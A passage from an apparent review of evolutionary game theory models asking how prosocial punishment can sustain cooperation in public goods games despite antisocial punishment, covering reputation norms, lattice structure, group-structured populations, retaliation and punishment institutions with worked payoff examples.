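|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-defector | −1 | 0 | about 40% | about 60–80% |
| Anti-neither | 0 | 0 | no higher than without reputation | high, but below anti-defector |
| Anti-both | −1 | −1 | no higher than without reputation | high, but below anti-defector |
| Anti-loner | 0 | −1 | no higher than without reputation | unstable, with mostly loners |

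Combining reputation with punishment thus raised cooperation well above what either achieved alone, unless the norm judged loners more harshly than defectors.

The cautious cooperator's choice shows why the treatment of loners matters. Suppose two of the other four players contribute. If the remaining two abstain, she should join in, because three contributors with no defectors earn 2 each and a loner earns 1. If the remaining two defect, she should abstain, because contributing would earn her only 0.8.

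| The other four players | What pays her better | Anti-defector average | Anti-neither average | Anti-both average | Anti-loner average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two contributors, two loners | contributing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Two contributors, two defectors | abstaining | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

She contributes only when the average is above 0, so she makes the right choice in both groups only under the anti-defector norm. Under the anti-neither norm the defectors exploit her, and under the anti-both norm she misses a chance to cooperate. Under the anti-loner norm she makes the wrong choice in both groups.

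A bad reputation also does little to discourage loners, because their payoff σ doesn't depend on what others think of them. It mainly discourages others from joining groups where some people have recently abstained. Cooperators need to be able to abstain when there are too many defectors and return afterwards, and a norm that condemns abstaining makes it harder to return.

### Why so few players still punish

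Under the anti-defector norm, the successful strategies in this model did not usually combine conditional cooperation with prosocial punishment. Between 75% and 81% of the players who used each of the five most common strategies punished nobody. Most of the rest punished defectors, loners or both. Each habit that involved punishing cooperators accounted for about 1% or less.

The norm itself does not discourage antisocial punishment, since a contributor who fines other contributors keeps her good reputation. But fining them greatly reduces her own payoff. In a group of five where everyone contributes, she loses 4 in every round by fining the other four.

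Loners had earlier used antisocial punishment to stop cooperators from returning, but Podder and colleagues found that it could not keep out the conditional strategies in the same way. This is probably because a cautious cooperator in a group with four loners sees an average reputation of 0 and abstains, so nobody fines her for cooperating. An unconditional cooperator in the same group would pay four fines before earning anything from the public good.

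Punishment was rare, but cooperation was much lower with reputation alone. The model depends on mutation to keep supplying punishers, who deter some defection but soon turn into non-punishers. Cooperation was highest when one to four mutants appeared every ten periods. It fell when mutants were rarer, and also when they were more common, because defectors and loners then arrived faster than others could convert them.

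Cooperation also depended on repeated contact. Podder and colleagues found that it fell to just over half its usual level when groups broke up after a single round. Their players therefore rely partly on direct experience of their group, not only on what they know about strangers. Changing the fine or the cost of punishing had little effect on cooperation, but a high payoff for abstaining eliminated it.

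The model assumes that everyone knows every reputation without error and accepts the same norm. All four norms give contributors the best reputation. Podder and colleagues justify this ranking by arguing that most working societies admire cooperation above other behaviour, but it means they assume part of what Boyd and Richerson's argument leaves open. Their simulations show which pro-cooperative norms can withstand antisocial punishment, but not that a population would adopt such a norm when it could also adopt one that honours defectors.

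### Recent models put reputation to another use

Newer work is mostly about how a target's reputation should guide punishment. In *Costly punishment sustains indirect reciprocity under low defection detectability* (2024), a donor may help, refuse or punish, depending on whether the recipient has a good or bad reputation. Observers then judge the donor by what she did and to whom. They sometimes mistake a refusal for help, because defectors have an incentive to disguise what they do. *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (2025) applies this approach to cases where players lack some information about reputations.

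In Hilbe and Traulsen's 2012 model, donors use reputation to avoid punishment, whereas the donors here use it to decide whom to punish. The newer approach makes it possible to ask whether punishing someone in good standing should harm the punisher's reputation, a question neither Hilbe and Traulsen nor Podder and colleagues consider.

The 2012 and 2021 models include antisocial punishers, so they are the more direct evidence that reputation can protect cooperation when anyone may punish anyone.

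Both models draw players' partners from the whole population, so players need plenty of information to make up for the lack of lasting ties. Other researchers have looked for a remedy that doesn't depend on reputation, in populations whose members interact mainly with neighbours or within their own groups.

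## Does it help if people interact mainly with neighbours or within groups?

Both can help under some conditions. On a lattice, cooperators who punish defectors can overcome antisocial punishment if the population is very large and punishing lowers the punisher's own payoff by neither too little nor too much. In a population that splits into random groups, antisocial punishment undoes much of the benefit of prosocial punishment, and cooperation evolves only if the groups are small.

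### Why neighbours help cooperators

When players interact with their neighbours and copy them, cooperators end up beside other cooperators. *Phase transitions and symmetry breaking of cooperation on lattices* (Hauert and Szabó, 2025) explains that these clusters support cooperation because defectors can exploit fewer of the cooperators in them. If anyone could meet anyone instead, defectors would benefit from as many contributors as cooperators do.

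Attila Szolnoki and Matjaž Perc studied this effect together with antisocial punishment in *Second-order freeriding on antisocial punishment restores the effectiveness of prosocial punishment* (2017). Their players live on a square lattice with four neighbours each. Each player forms a group of five with her neighbours and also belongs to the four groups centred on them. She plays a public goods game in each of the five groups and adds up the payoffs.

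Suppose nobody punishes, with r = 3 and c = 1. Cooperators fill the left half of the lattice and defectors fill the right half. A cooperator on the border earns 5.8 and the defector facing her earns 4.2, because most of the cooperator's partners also contribute. But copying is partly random, so the border soon becomes uneven. A cooperator who sticks out into the defectors' half earns only 2.2, while the defectors on either side of her earn 5.4.

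Raising r from 3 to 3.8 increases cooperators' lead on a straight border from 1.6 to 3.4 and reduces their deficit where the border is uneven from 3.2 to 2.7. In the simulations, cooperators who don't punish die out at r = 3 but survive alongside defectors at r = 3.8. Without the lattice, they would survive only if r exceeded 5.

### Defectors who will not pay to punish

Szolnoki and Perc included four strategies: plain cooperators, punishing cooperators, plain defectors and antisocial defectors. The cost γ and the fine β are the same for both kinds of punisher. (They quote totals for punishing all four partners in a group, which are four times the figures given here.)

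The simulation repeatedly picks a random player x and one of her neighbours, y. If their payoffs are Πx and Πy, then y copies x with probability

1/(1 + exp[(Πy − Πx)/K]), with K = 0.5.

If they earn the same, the probability is one half. If x earns 1 more, it is 88%, and if x earns 1 less, it is 12%.

At r = 3.8, where clusters can survive without punishment, antisocial punishment hardly matters. With γ = 0.1, punishing cooperators replace plain cooperators once β exceeds 0.057, and they eliminate all defectors once it exceeds 0.09. They succeed even though each act of punishment lowers their own payoff more than the target's. One reason is that a lone defector inside a cluster of punishers receives 20 fines, four in each of her five games, whereas each of her immediate neighbours punishes her only twice. Antisocial defectors survive only in a small range where punishing barely lowers the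 punisher's payoff. With γ = 0.005, they replace plain defectors once β passes 0.071, but punishing cooperators drive them out at a slightly larger fine.

At r = 3, punishing cooperators cannot survive for any β and γ when antisocial defectors are their only opponents. The payoffs at the border between them may help explain this. The table gives the cooperators' payoff lead over the defectors beside them when β = 0.2 and γ = 0.09.

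| Shape of the border | Nobody punishes | Punishing cooperators against plain defectors | Punishing cooperators against antisocial defectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | +1.6 | +2.4 | +1.6 |
| One cooperator sticks out | −3.2 | −2.6 | −4.4 |
| One defector sticks out | −3.2 | −1.4 | −2.0 |

Punishment improves the cooperators' position against plain defectors in every row. Against antisocial defectors, the two sides' fines cancel out along a straight border. Along an uneven border, the fines help cooperators in one place as much as they hurt them in another. The outcome then depends on r, as it would without punishment, and r = 3 is too low for cooperators to win.

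Yet when all four strategies are present, punishing cooperators can take over the whole lattice at these same values of β and γ, because of the plain defectors. An antisocial defector on a straight border with punishing cooperators punishes seven times, which lowers her payoff by 0.63. A plain defector in the same place avoids this loss, so her neighbours copy her. Plain defectors are second-order free riders on antisocial punishment, and they spread into the antisocial defectors' territory wherever there are cooperators nearby to punish.

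Szolnoki and Perc's simulations show how this plays out from a random start on a lattice of 640,000 players.

1. Both kinds of cooperator decline quickly, because they have not yet formed clusters.
2. A small cluster of punishing cooperators happens to survive inside an area of plain defectors.
3. The cluster grows, with a thin layer of plain defectors around it. On the outside of this layer, plain defectors replace antisocial ones. On the inside, punishing cooperators replace plain defectors.
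4. Once the antisocial defectors have gone, punishing cooperators replace the remaining plain defectors.

In another simulation, Szolnoki and Perc placed two blocks of punishing cooperators among antisocial defectors. The large block, which had no layer of plain defectors, shrank. The small block had such a layer and grew until it filled the lattice.

A higher cost of punishing (γ) therefore makes it harder for punishing cooperators to replace plain defectors along their shared border, but easier for plain defectors to replace antisocial ones along theirs. At r = 3, the result depends on the ratio of γ to β.

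| Cost relative to the fine | Example | Outcome at r = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | – | antisocial defectors prevail |
| Low | γ = 0.016, β = 0.13 | punishing cooperators, plain defectors and antisocial defectors replace one another in an endless cycle |
| Moderate | γ = 0.09, β = 0.2 | punishing cooperators take over |
| Too high | – | defectors take over |

On this lattice, reducing the payoff that punishers give up to punish can hurt cooperation. It lets cooperators punish more easily, but it also removes the plain defectors' advantage over antisocial ones. If r falls further, cooperation can still survive, but it needs larger fines.

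### Why the 2010 lattice gave a different answer

In a 2010 lattice model, Rand and his co-authors found that cooperative mutants could not invade a population of defectors when players could punish cooperators. Their model differs from Szolnoki and Perc's in several ways.

| | 2010 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Game | Prisoner's Dilemma between pairs | public goods game in overlapping groups of five |
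| Updating | low scorers die and neighbours replace them (viability) | players copy neighbours, usually those who earn more |
| Strategies | eight | four |
| What the result concerns | cooperative mutants among defectors | all four strategies, equally common at the start |

Szolnoki and Perc blame the size of the lattice. In a small population, punishing cooperators usually die out before a cluster can form in the right place, and even among 640,000 players they barely survived. The updating rule does not seem to be the cause, because repeating the simulations with viability updating led to the same outcome, though more slowly.

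This explains the difference well, but the 2010 result still matters because real communities are often small and a cluster has to form before it can grow. At the values above, a single punishing cooperator among plain defectors would end with a payoff of −3.8 and her neighbours with 0.8, so the chance that a given neighbour copies her is about 1 in 10,000. The 2010 finding that lone mutants fail is therefore compatible with the 2017 finding that a small cluster can grow.

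The smaller set of strategies leaves out spiteful players and cooperators who punish cooperators, the types that displaced punishing cooperators in Armao's analysis. They might do less damage here. In an area where everyone else is a punishing cooperator, a spiteful cooperator would punish 20 times, losing γ each time, while each immediate neighbour would be fined only twice, losing β each time. She would get ahead of her neighbours only if β exceeded 10γ, so spiteful cooperators could spread if γ were very low. In the example where punishing cooperators win, β is little more than twice γ.

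Szolnoki and Perc's players also change strategy only by copying one another, so a strategy that dies out never returns. In earlier models, plain cooperators drifted into populations of punishing cooperators and made it easier for defectors to invade, but this cannot happen here once punishing cooperators fill the lattice. The simulations therefore show which strategy wins from a random start, but not how long it would last if players occasionally tried a new strategy.

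Local interaction may limit this danger too, because plain cooperators away from punishers have to face defectors without the punishers' help. Flores and Fernandes (2020), in *Symbiotic behaviour in the Public Goods Game with altruistic punishment*, found that in some conditions where punishing greatly reduces the punisher's own payoff, defectors eliminate plain cooperators or punishers on their own, but a cluster containing both can survive. Nobody in their model can punish cooperators, though.

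### Groups that form, grow and mix again

Groups could also favour prosocial punishment because a group of cooperators produces more than a group of defectors. Rand and his co-authors had suggested informally that a population divided into groups would therefore resist antisocial punishment. Simon Powers, Daniel Taylor and Joanna Bryson tested this idea in *Punishment can promote defection in group-structured populations* (2012), using the same four strategies as Szolnoki and Perc. Each cycle of their model has four stages.

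1. A population of 500 splits at random into groups of n.
2. Members of each group play the public goods game, punish one another and reproduce according to their payoffs. This lasts for T generations, so groups with higher payoffs grow larger.
3. All groups dissolve into one pool, which shrinks back to 500 without changing the strategies' shares.
4. Each individual has a 1% chance of switching to another strategy at random.

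A player gives up 0.1 to contribute, which produces 0.9 for the group to share, so r = 9. She loses 0.5 if the whole group punishes her, and 0.1 if she punishes the whole group. These losses are proportionally smaller with fewer punishers or targets. All four strategies are equally common at the start, except where Powers and colleagues replace one kind of punisher with players who behave the same way but don't punish.

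With groups that dissolve after every generation (T = 1), cooperation evolved in the following cases.

| Who can punish | Group sizes in which cooperation evolved |
|---|---|
| Nobody | below 9 |
| Cooperators and defectors | below 9 |
| Only cooperators | below 14 |
| Only defectors | below 7 |

The limit of 9 in the first row is the point at which n equals r. In smaller groups, contributing makes a player better off in absolute terms. Defectors in her group still do better than she does, but groups with more contributors grow faster, which more than offsets this disadvantage. In groups of seven or eight, antisocial punishment alone promotes defection by preventing cooperation that would benefit the cooperators themselves.

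If cooperators and defectors can punish each other, the effects cancel out and cooperation evolves in exactly the same groups as without punishment. Powers and colleagues found that this held for other fines and costs, even when punishing cost as much as being punished.

The table uses their formulas for contests between two strategies, with the values above, for groups that dissolve after every generation. Each figure is the share of the whole population that cooperators must exceed before they can spread.

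| Group size | Punishing cooperators against plain defectors | Plain cooperators against antisocial defectors | Punishing cooperators against antisocial defectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 67% | 42% |
| 9 | 17% | 83% | 50% |
| 20 | 26% | 93% | 55% |
| Very large | 33% | 100% | 58% |

For very large groups, the two formulas for punishing cooperators are the same as Armao's tipping points in the two-player game. Smaller groups lower every threshold, but antisocial defectors remain much harder to displace than plain ones in each row.

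Powers and colleagues then let groups stay together for several generations. Without punishment, this harms cooperation because defectors have more time to take over each group. With prosocial punishment, it can help. In a group of only punishing cooperators and plain defectors, the punishers win once they make up more than a third of the group. The group then earns more in every generation, so the longer it lasts, the larger its share of the next pool.

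This depends on some groups starting above the threshold by luck. If 25% of the population are punishing cooperators, a random group of ten has a 22% chance of containing at least four of them, while a group of 40 has only a 10% chance of containing at least 14. Antisocial defectors raise the threshold, up to 7/12 if they are the only defectors in the group. (The paper prints 5/12, but its formula gives 7/12.) Fewer groups then reach the threshold, so cooperation needs smaller groups, whose composition varies more. This effect grows with the size of the fine, and with the cost of punishing at 0.1, it disappeared when the fine was below 0.4.

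Second-order free riding on antisocial punishment also occurs here. When the whole population formed a single group, antisocial defectors levelled off at about 40%, below the roughly 50% that drift alone would produce, because punishing the few cooperators that arose by mutation kept lowering their own payoffs. This did not restore cooperation as it did on the lattice, because the population mixes completely in every cycle and no layer of plain defectors can form between cooperators and antisocial punishers.

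Powers and colleagues conclude that punishment in such a population does not explain cooperation in large groups of unrelated people. However, their groups have no internal structure, and they note that real large groups may have some. They also study only whether punishment lasts once it is fairly common, not how it begins.

Group membership can also determine who punishes whom. *Punishment in bipartite societies* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) models a population divided into two camps, where cooperators punish only defectors from the other camp. When r and the fine are low, this promotes cooperation better than punishing all defectors, as long as both camps punish equally strongly. If one camp punishes more strongly than the other, defectors exploit the less protected camp and cooperation declines in both. No one punishes cooperators in this model, although conflict between camps is a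 likely setting for antisocial punishment.

### When punished players can hit back

Antisocial defectors in these models punish cooperators whether or not the cooperators have punished them. Retaliation is a narrower form of antisocial punishment, in which a defector harms only those who have punished her. *Evolution of cooperation, punishment and retaliation* (Janssen, 2013) reports that in a model Janssen published with C. Bushman in 2008, cooperation and prosocial punishment did not evolve in larger populations once players could retaliate.

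Wolff (2009), in *Counterpunishment revisited*, found that the effect of retaliation depends on how frequent it is. His players are partly conformist, like Henrich and Boyd's. Frequent retaliation reduced the range of starting populations that ended in cooperation, but rare retaliation widened it. The model measures each difference in payoff against the largest difference possible. Retaliation lowers the worst possible payoff and so increases that largest difference, which makes ordinary differences count for less and conformism for more. The benefit of rare retaliation therefore depends on this assumption about how people compare payoffs.

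Both models assume that some defectors retaliate, without explaining what they gain by it. *Retaliation and the role for punishment in the evolution of cooperation* (Wolff, 2012) offers an explanation based on repeated play. Groups of three play a public goods game for an uncertain number of rounds, and there are four types of player.

- Punishing cooperators contribute and punish defectors. If someone retaliates, they stop punishing and behave like conditional cooperators.
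- Conditional cooperators contribute as long as at least one other player contributed in the previous round.
- Reluctant cooperators defect until someone punishes them, and then behave like conditional cooperators.
- Retaliators always defect and always hit back.

Suppose that c = 1, γ = 0.5 and β = 1.5, and that a retaliator joins two punishing cooperators. In the first round, both of them punish her and she punishes both of them, which lowers her payoff by 2(β + γ) = 4. After that they leave her alone. She keeps 1 in every round, including the first, by not contributing. Retaliation therefore benefits her if the average number of rounds exceeds 2(β + γ)/c, which is four in this example.

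Retaliators therefore gain personally from harming cooperators, which antisocial defectors usually do not. Longer relationships usually favour cooperation, but here they favour defectors by giving them more time to benefit from the peace that retaliation secures.

When games last 2.5 rounds on average, a population of punishing cooperators can keep retaliators out. In games of five rounds it can't, but some cooperation remains. If each contribution is worth 4 to the rest of the group, conditional cooperators can settle at half the population, alongside retaliators and reluctant cooperators. Starting among defectors, conditional cooperators must first exceed one sixth of the population to reach that share. Punishing cooperators can help them pass this threshold by making reluctant cooperators contribute, after which the punishing cooperators die out.

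Mutation gives punishers a more lasting role. With a mutation rate of 1% and games of five rounds, players contributed 60% of the time in the first round and 53% in later rounds, compared with 50% and 37.5% without mutation. In shorter games, weak mutation produced brief periods of cooperation between longer periods of defection. With any mutation, punishment could not keep the whole population cooperative.

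Wolff leaves out unprovoked antisocial punishment because experiments designed to separate it from retaliation had found no evidence of it, though he notes that nobody had run such an experiment in the places where antisocial punishment is most common. He also includes only a small set of the many strategies that repeated play allows, chosen based on laboratory behaviour. Adding a few of the others did not overturn the equilibria.

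### Does punishing richer defectors solve the problem?

Tetsushi Ohdaira proposes that people punish according to differences in payoff. In Ohdaira (2016), *Evolution of cooperation by the introduction of the probabilistic peer-punishment*, 1,000 players on a network play the Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours. Each player may punish a defector who earns more than they do. The probability of punishment rises with the gap in payoff and reaches 100% when the defector earns at least twice as much. Each punishment reduces both players' payoffs by the same amount, 15% of the punisher's payoff.

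On a random network where players had four links on average, the rule raised the number of cooperators after 300 generations from about 423 to 819. When players always punished richer defectors, however small the gap, the number was only 609. Nearly everyone cooperated on regular networks and on networks where a few players had very many links.

Ohdaira's 2016 model excludes antisocial punishment by assumption. Everyone follows the same rule, only defectors can be targets, and no strategy of punishing cooperators can appear, so none can evolve. Ohdaira nevertheless writes that the rule prevents antisocial punishment, and repeats this in *A remarkable effect of the combination of probabilistic peer-punishment and coevolutionary mechanism* (2017) for a version in which players can also break and form links.

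Restricting punishment to defectors matters because clustered cooperators often earn more than the defectors next to them. On the straight border described earlier, the cooperator earns 5.8 and the defector 4.2. If players punished anyone who earned more than they did, the defector would punish the cooperator.

Ohdaira's 2026 model, in which loners can also punish, still assumes that players tend to punish according to payoff. To show that this tendency solves the problem, a model would have to let players who have it compete against players who punish cooperators regardless of payoff.

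### What recent lattice models leave out

Much of the newer work on local interaction still lets players punish only defectors. Wen, He and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect punishment can outperform direct punishment in promoting cooperation in structured populations*, compare two ways of choosing whom to punish on a lattice where everyone has eight neighbours. Direct punishers fine defectors among their own neighbours, while indirect punishers fine defectors among the 16 players just beyond, who may be harming the punisher's neighbours.

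Indirect punishment produced more cooperation than direct punishment when γ was below 0.04, given a fine of β = 0.2 and a temptation to defect strong enough to eliminate cooperation when nobody punishes. More punishers then fined the defectors at the edge of a cluster, and each punisher lost little extra payoff. But indirect punishers lost payoff on more targets, so cooperation disappeared once γ exceeded 0.1, compared with 0.15 under direct punishment.

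A larger fine did not always help either. At γ = 0.03, indirect punishment established cooperation with a fine of β = 0.1, but as the fine rose, second-order free riders replaced the punishers. Cooperation returned only above β = 0.58. Wen and colleagues include defectors who punish other defectors, but nobody who punishes cooperators. If antisocial defectors were added, indirect punishment would let them punish cooperators deep inside a cluster, which direct punishment cannot do, so the comparison between the two could turn out differently.

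*LMFPPO-UBP* (2026) simulates players who learn by trial and error on a lattice, and it removes the decision to punish. Each defector automatically loses an amount proportional to the number of cooperators around her, without reducing anyone else's payoff, so neither antisocial punishment nor second-order free riding can arise.

A few models include both prosocial and antisocial punishment. *Antisocial peer exclusion does not eliminate the effectiveness of prosocial peer exclusion* (2024) replaces fines with exclusion in a public goods game among neighbours, and finds that prosocial exclusion remains effective in structured populations even when antisocial exclusion is possible. *The evolution of punishing institutions* keeps fines but places players on a lattice, where cooperators and defectors pay into rival punishment funds.

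## Do shared punishment institutions or prior agreements withstand antisocial punishment?

Cooperation can survive antisocial punishment if players can see a punishment institution before they decide whether to contribute, even when defectors can set up a rival institution to punish cooperators. Agreements made before the game can also protect cooperation. Both results assume reliable enforcement. Hidden institutions protect cooperation less well, and coordinating punishment is not enough for cooperators to displace defectors who also coordinate.

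### Paying for punishment in advance

Most of the models so far use peer punishment, in which each player decides whom to punish after seeing what the others did. Under pool punishment, players pay before the game into a fund that fines defectors, much as taxes pay for a police force. *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* (Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues, 2010) compares the two in an optional public goods game. The other members of the group share each contribution, so a contributor gets nothing back from her own. A pool punisher also pays γ in advance, and each defector loses β for every pool punisher in the group.

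Pool punishment is expensive because players pay into a punishment fund even when nobody defects. With n = 5, r = 3, c = 1 and γ = β = 0.7, five pool punishers earn 1.3 each, while five peer punishers earn 2 each. But anyone can see who has not paid into the fund, so second-order free riders are exposed even when everyone contributes to the public good.

The table shows the share of time a population of 100 spends in each state when mutations are rare and players always copy those who earn more.

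| Punishment available | Second-order free riders also fined? | Pool punishers | Peer punishers | Plain cooperators | Defectors | Loners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool | No | 14% | – | 29% | 29% | 29% |
| Pool | Yes | 100% | – | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Pool and peer | No | 0.3% | 95% | 2% | 2% | 1% |
| Pool and peer | Yes | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In Sigmund and colleagues' model, a punishment fund lasts only if it also fines people who contribute to the public good but not to the fund. Players must also be able to abstain, because defectors take over if everyone has to play. Sigmund and colleagues assume that the fund always collects its fines and that players ignore the fund when they choose whether to contribute. They acknowledge that they left out antisocial punishment.

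They also point out that real institutions usually forbid private punishment. Such bans may reduce cooperation. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (2026) simulates an institution that can fine defectors, players who punish, players who reward, or any combination of these. Fining only defectors produced the most cooperation, and also fining players who punish lowered it appreciably.

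### Punishing only when enough others will

Pool punishment does not explain how a few punishers could get started in a population that cannot opt out. In *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010) propose that punishers first check how many others will join them. Each willing punisher gives up some of her payoff to send a signal, and she cooperates and punishes only if at least τ others have signalled too. Otherwise she defects, and her only loss is what she gave up to signal.

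Punishers also lose less when they act together. When m players punish one defector, each loses γ/m², for a total of γ/m. With γ = 1.5, a lone punisher loses 1.5, while four punishers lose about 0.09 each, or 0.38 in total. The defector loses β = 1.5 in both cases.

Boyd and his co-authors studied groups of 18 that stay together for 25 rounds on average. When groups form at random, a mixture of punishers and non-punishers can be stable, but so can a population with no punishers at all. In their main examples, punishers spread from very small numbers only under three conditions:

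- The total benefit of contributing was four times its cost.
- Members of a group were slightly related, and so shared a strategy more often than chance would predict.
- The threshold τ was between 1 and 3.

With τ = 3, four willing punishers in a group of 18 are enough. Such groups achieved about two thirds of the gains possible with higher thresholds.

Second-order free riders don't destroy this arrangement. In a group with exactly τ + 1 punishers, punishment stops if any one of them withdraws, so each has a reason to continue. The model assumes that everyone can count the signals, that signalling lowers the signaller's payoff enough to discourage bluffing, and that nobody can punish cooperators.

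McCabe and Rand (2014), in *Coordinated Punishment Does Not Proliferate When Defectors Can Also Punish Cooperators*, let defectors coordinate punishment too. Cooperators who coordinated punishment could still invade a population of plain defectors, but not one of coordinated antisocial punishers. They conclude that punishment gives cooperators no competitive advantage when defectors can also use it.

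Each punisher loses less per target when more of them punish together, which probably contributes to this result. In a group of 18, four coordinated cooperators might face 14 coordinated antisocial defectors. If Boyd, Gintis and Bowles's formula applies to both sides, each cooperator loses 1.3 by punishing the 14 defectors, whereas each defector loses only 0.03 by punishing the four cooperators. Coordination therefore helps the larger side, which works against newcomers because they start out as the smaller one.

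### When nobody can see the institutions

García and Traulsen (2019), in *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space*, include prosocial and antisocial funds on equal terms in a three-stage game.

1. Each player supports a prosocial institution, an antisocial institution, both or neither. Supporting an institution costs γ. It comes into existence if at least k players support it, and in the main version k = 1.
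2. Each player decides whether to contribute c. The contribution grows by a factor of r, and the other n − 1 players share it.
3. Each defector loses β for every supporter of the prosocial institution, and each contributor loses β for every supporter of the antisocial one.

If players can see the institutions, they can make their contribution depend on which ones exist. There are four possibilities (neither, only the prosocial one, only the antisocial one, or both), and a player may contribute or defect in each, which gives 2⁴ = 16 plans. Combining these with the four choices of support gives 64 strategies, and abstaining is the 65th. Players who abstain (loners) can neither punish nor be punished, as in the authors' 2012 model.

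If the institutions are hidden, a player who takes part must always contribute or always defect. This leaves nine strategies: two actions combined with four choices of support, plus abstaining. García and Traulsen simulated 50 players with n = 5, r = 3, c = 1, σ = 1, γ = 0.7 and β = 1.5, and compared these nine strategies with the four in the 2010 model. Adding the other strategies, including support for an antisocial institution, reduced cooperation by six percentage points. Defection rose by about four points, and abstention rose from 44% to 46%.

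Antisocial institutions harm cooperation while cooperators are being displaced. In a group of two cooperators and three plain defectors, each cooperator ends with a payoff of −0.25 and each defector with 1.5. If the three defectors support an antisocial institution, each defector's payoff falls to 0.8, but each cooperator's falls to −4.75, so the defectors' lead grows from 1.75 to 5.55.

This advantage disappears once no cooperators are left. Supporters of an antisocial institution still contribute to it when there is nobody to punish, so they earn −0.7 each. Plain defectors earn 0 and loners earn 1, so either can replace them. This constant contribution rules out the drift that made antisocial punishers common in the models of Rand and his co-authors. The exemption for loners probably also helps limit the damage.

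Even without antisocial punishment, the population abstained 44% of the time, so the small loss does not show that hidden institutions succeed.

### What changes when players can see them

Visible institutions allow a new kind of player, the opportunist, who supports no institution and contributes only if she sees a prosocial one. When García and Traulsen simulated all 65 strategies, the population spent the vast majority of its time in a stable mixture of opportunists and supporters of the prosocial institution.

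The size of each group follows from their payoffs. Let x be the share of opportunists, and let everyone else support the prosocial institution. A supporter brings the institution into existence by herself, so everyone in her group contributes. She receives rc from the others' contributions and pays for her own contribution and for the institution. Her payoff is

rc − c − γ.

An opportunist earns rc − c if at least one of her n − 1 partners is a supporter. If all of them are opportunists, nobody contributes and she earns 0. This happens with probability xⁿ⁻¹, so her average payoff is

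(rc − c)(1 − xⁿ⁻¹).

The two payoffs are equal when (rc − c)xⁿ⁻¹ = γ, which gives

x* = (γ/(rc − c))^(1/(n−1)).

With n = 5, r = 3, c = 1 and γ = 0.7, x* is the fourth root of 0.35, or about 0.77. About 27% of random groups (0.77⁵) then consist entirely of opportunists. The other 73% have an institution, and everyone in them contributes. In the simulations, 23% of players supported the institution and players cooperated in 73% of games, as the formula predicts.

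The mixture of supporters and opportunists is stable. When supporters become rarer, opportunists more often end up in groups where nobody contributes, so supporters earn more than opportunists. Opportunists do better when supporters are more common, because they can let the supporters fund the institution. Second-order free riding therefore limits the number of punishers without eliminating them. Free riders gain no lasting advantage, since everyone earns 1.3 on average, the same as if all players had paid for the institution.

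Schoenmakers, Hilbe and colleagues (2014) had derived the same formula in *Sanctions as honest signals*, using a model without antisocial institutions. The table gives the formula's results for other values, with r = 3 and c = 1.

| Group size n | Cost of support γ | Supporters | Groups with an institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.35 | 35% | 89% |
| 5 | 0.7 | 23% | 73% |
| 5 | 1 | 16% | 58% |
| 10 | 0.7 | 11% | 69% |
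| 20 | 0.7 | 5% | 67% |

In larger groups, a smaller proportion of players needs to support an institution, and cooperation hardly declines. Individual reputation worked less well in large groups because players had to know how everyone else punished, whereas here they need to know only whether an institution exists. This result depends on one supporter being able to deter a group of any size. When an institution needs two supporters (k = 2), 43% of players in groups of five support it, and 72% of groups have an institution.

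### Leaving defection without opting out

Visibility also lets a population escape defection without loners. Opportunists can drift into a population of defectors, because without an institution they defect and earn 0 like everyone else. If one of them then switches to supporting a prosocial institution, her four partners contribute and she earns 1.3. Most other players still earn 0, so her strategy spreads.

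The same step fails when institutions are hidden. A lone supporter who contributes among plain defectors loses 1.7, and her partners go on defecting.

### Why an antisocial institution cannot invade

The prosocial and antisocial institutions cost the same and impose the same fines, but only the prosocial one becomes common. Suppose one player in the stable mixture switches to defecting and supporting an antisocial institution. In a group that also has a prosocial institution, she receives at most rc = 3 from the others. She pays γ = 0.7 for her institution and at least β = 1.5 in fines, so she earns at most 0.8, while players in the mixture earn 1.3. In general, she does worse whenever the fine β exceeds the cost of contributing, c, because rc − γ − β is then smaller than rc − c − γ.

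In a group without a prosocial institution, she usually earns −0.7, because the opportunists defect. Some versions of the opportunist contribute when they see only an antisocial institution, since evolution has little effect on how players respond to an institution they almost never meet. She could exploit these players, but across all groups she would still meet 0.92 supporters of the prosocial institution on average and lose 1.4 in fines, so she would earn about 0.9 at best.

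The difference arises because a prosocial institution leads opportunists to contribute, which benefits its supporter, while an antisocial institution at best leads them to stop contributing, so its supporter loses those contributions. When institutions are hidden, neither can change what others do, and the difference disappears.

These results assume that players see institutions accurately and that institutions do what they promise. García and Traulsen acknowledge that they leave out corruption, which could let a visible institution take payments without fining anyone. Schoenmakers and colleagues found that visibility need not be perfect for pool punishment to evolve. They also found that when payoffs had little effect on copying, the stable mixture did not form and loners became the most common type.

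García and Traulsen's simulations used a mutation rate of 0.001, so they don't show whether visible institutions would also protect cooperation under the frequent exploration that Hauser and colleagues studied.

### A fund with a limited budget

In García and Traulsen's model, a supporter pays the same whether her institution fines one defector or four. In *Evolution of prosocial punishment in unstructured and structured populations*, Salahshour (2021) objects to this feature of earlier pool models because it is unclear why the same payment should buy more punishment when there are more defectors. He instead gives each fund a fixed budget.

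Cooperators can each pay γ into a prosocial fund, and defectors can each pay γ into an antisocial one. Each fund grows by a factor of ρ. It spends a share α on fining members of its own side who did not pay, and the rest on fining the other side. The targets of each kind of fine split it equally.

Everyone must play, and players do not react to the funds when deciding whether to contribute. The model therefore does not need visible institutions, but it assumes that both funds can identify exactly who paid and always collect their fines. *The evolution of punishing institutions*, an earlier version of the same study, compares the payments to taxes and the fines on a fund's own side to penalties for tax evasion.

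Suppose n = 9, ρ = 5, α = 0.5 and c = γ = 1. If eight players pay into the prosocial fund, it has 40 to spend, half on players who contribute to the public good without paying into the fund and half on defectors. The ninth player loses 20 in either case. With eight supporters, an antisocial fund would also take 20 from the ninth player if she cooperated, or if she defected without paying into it.

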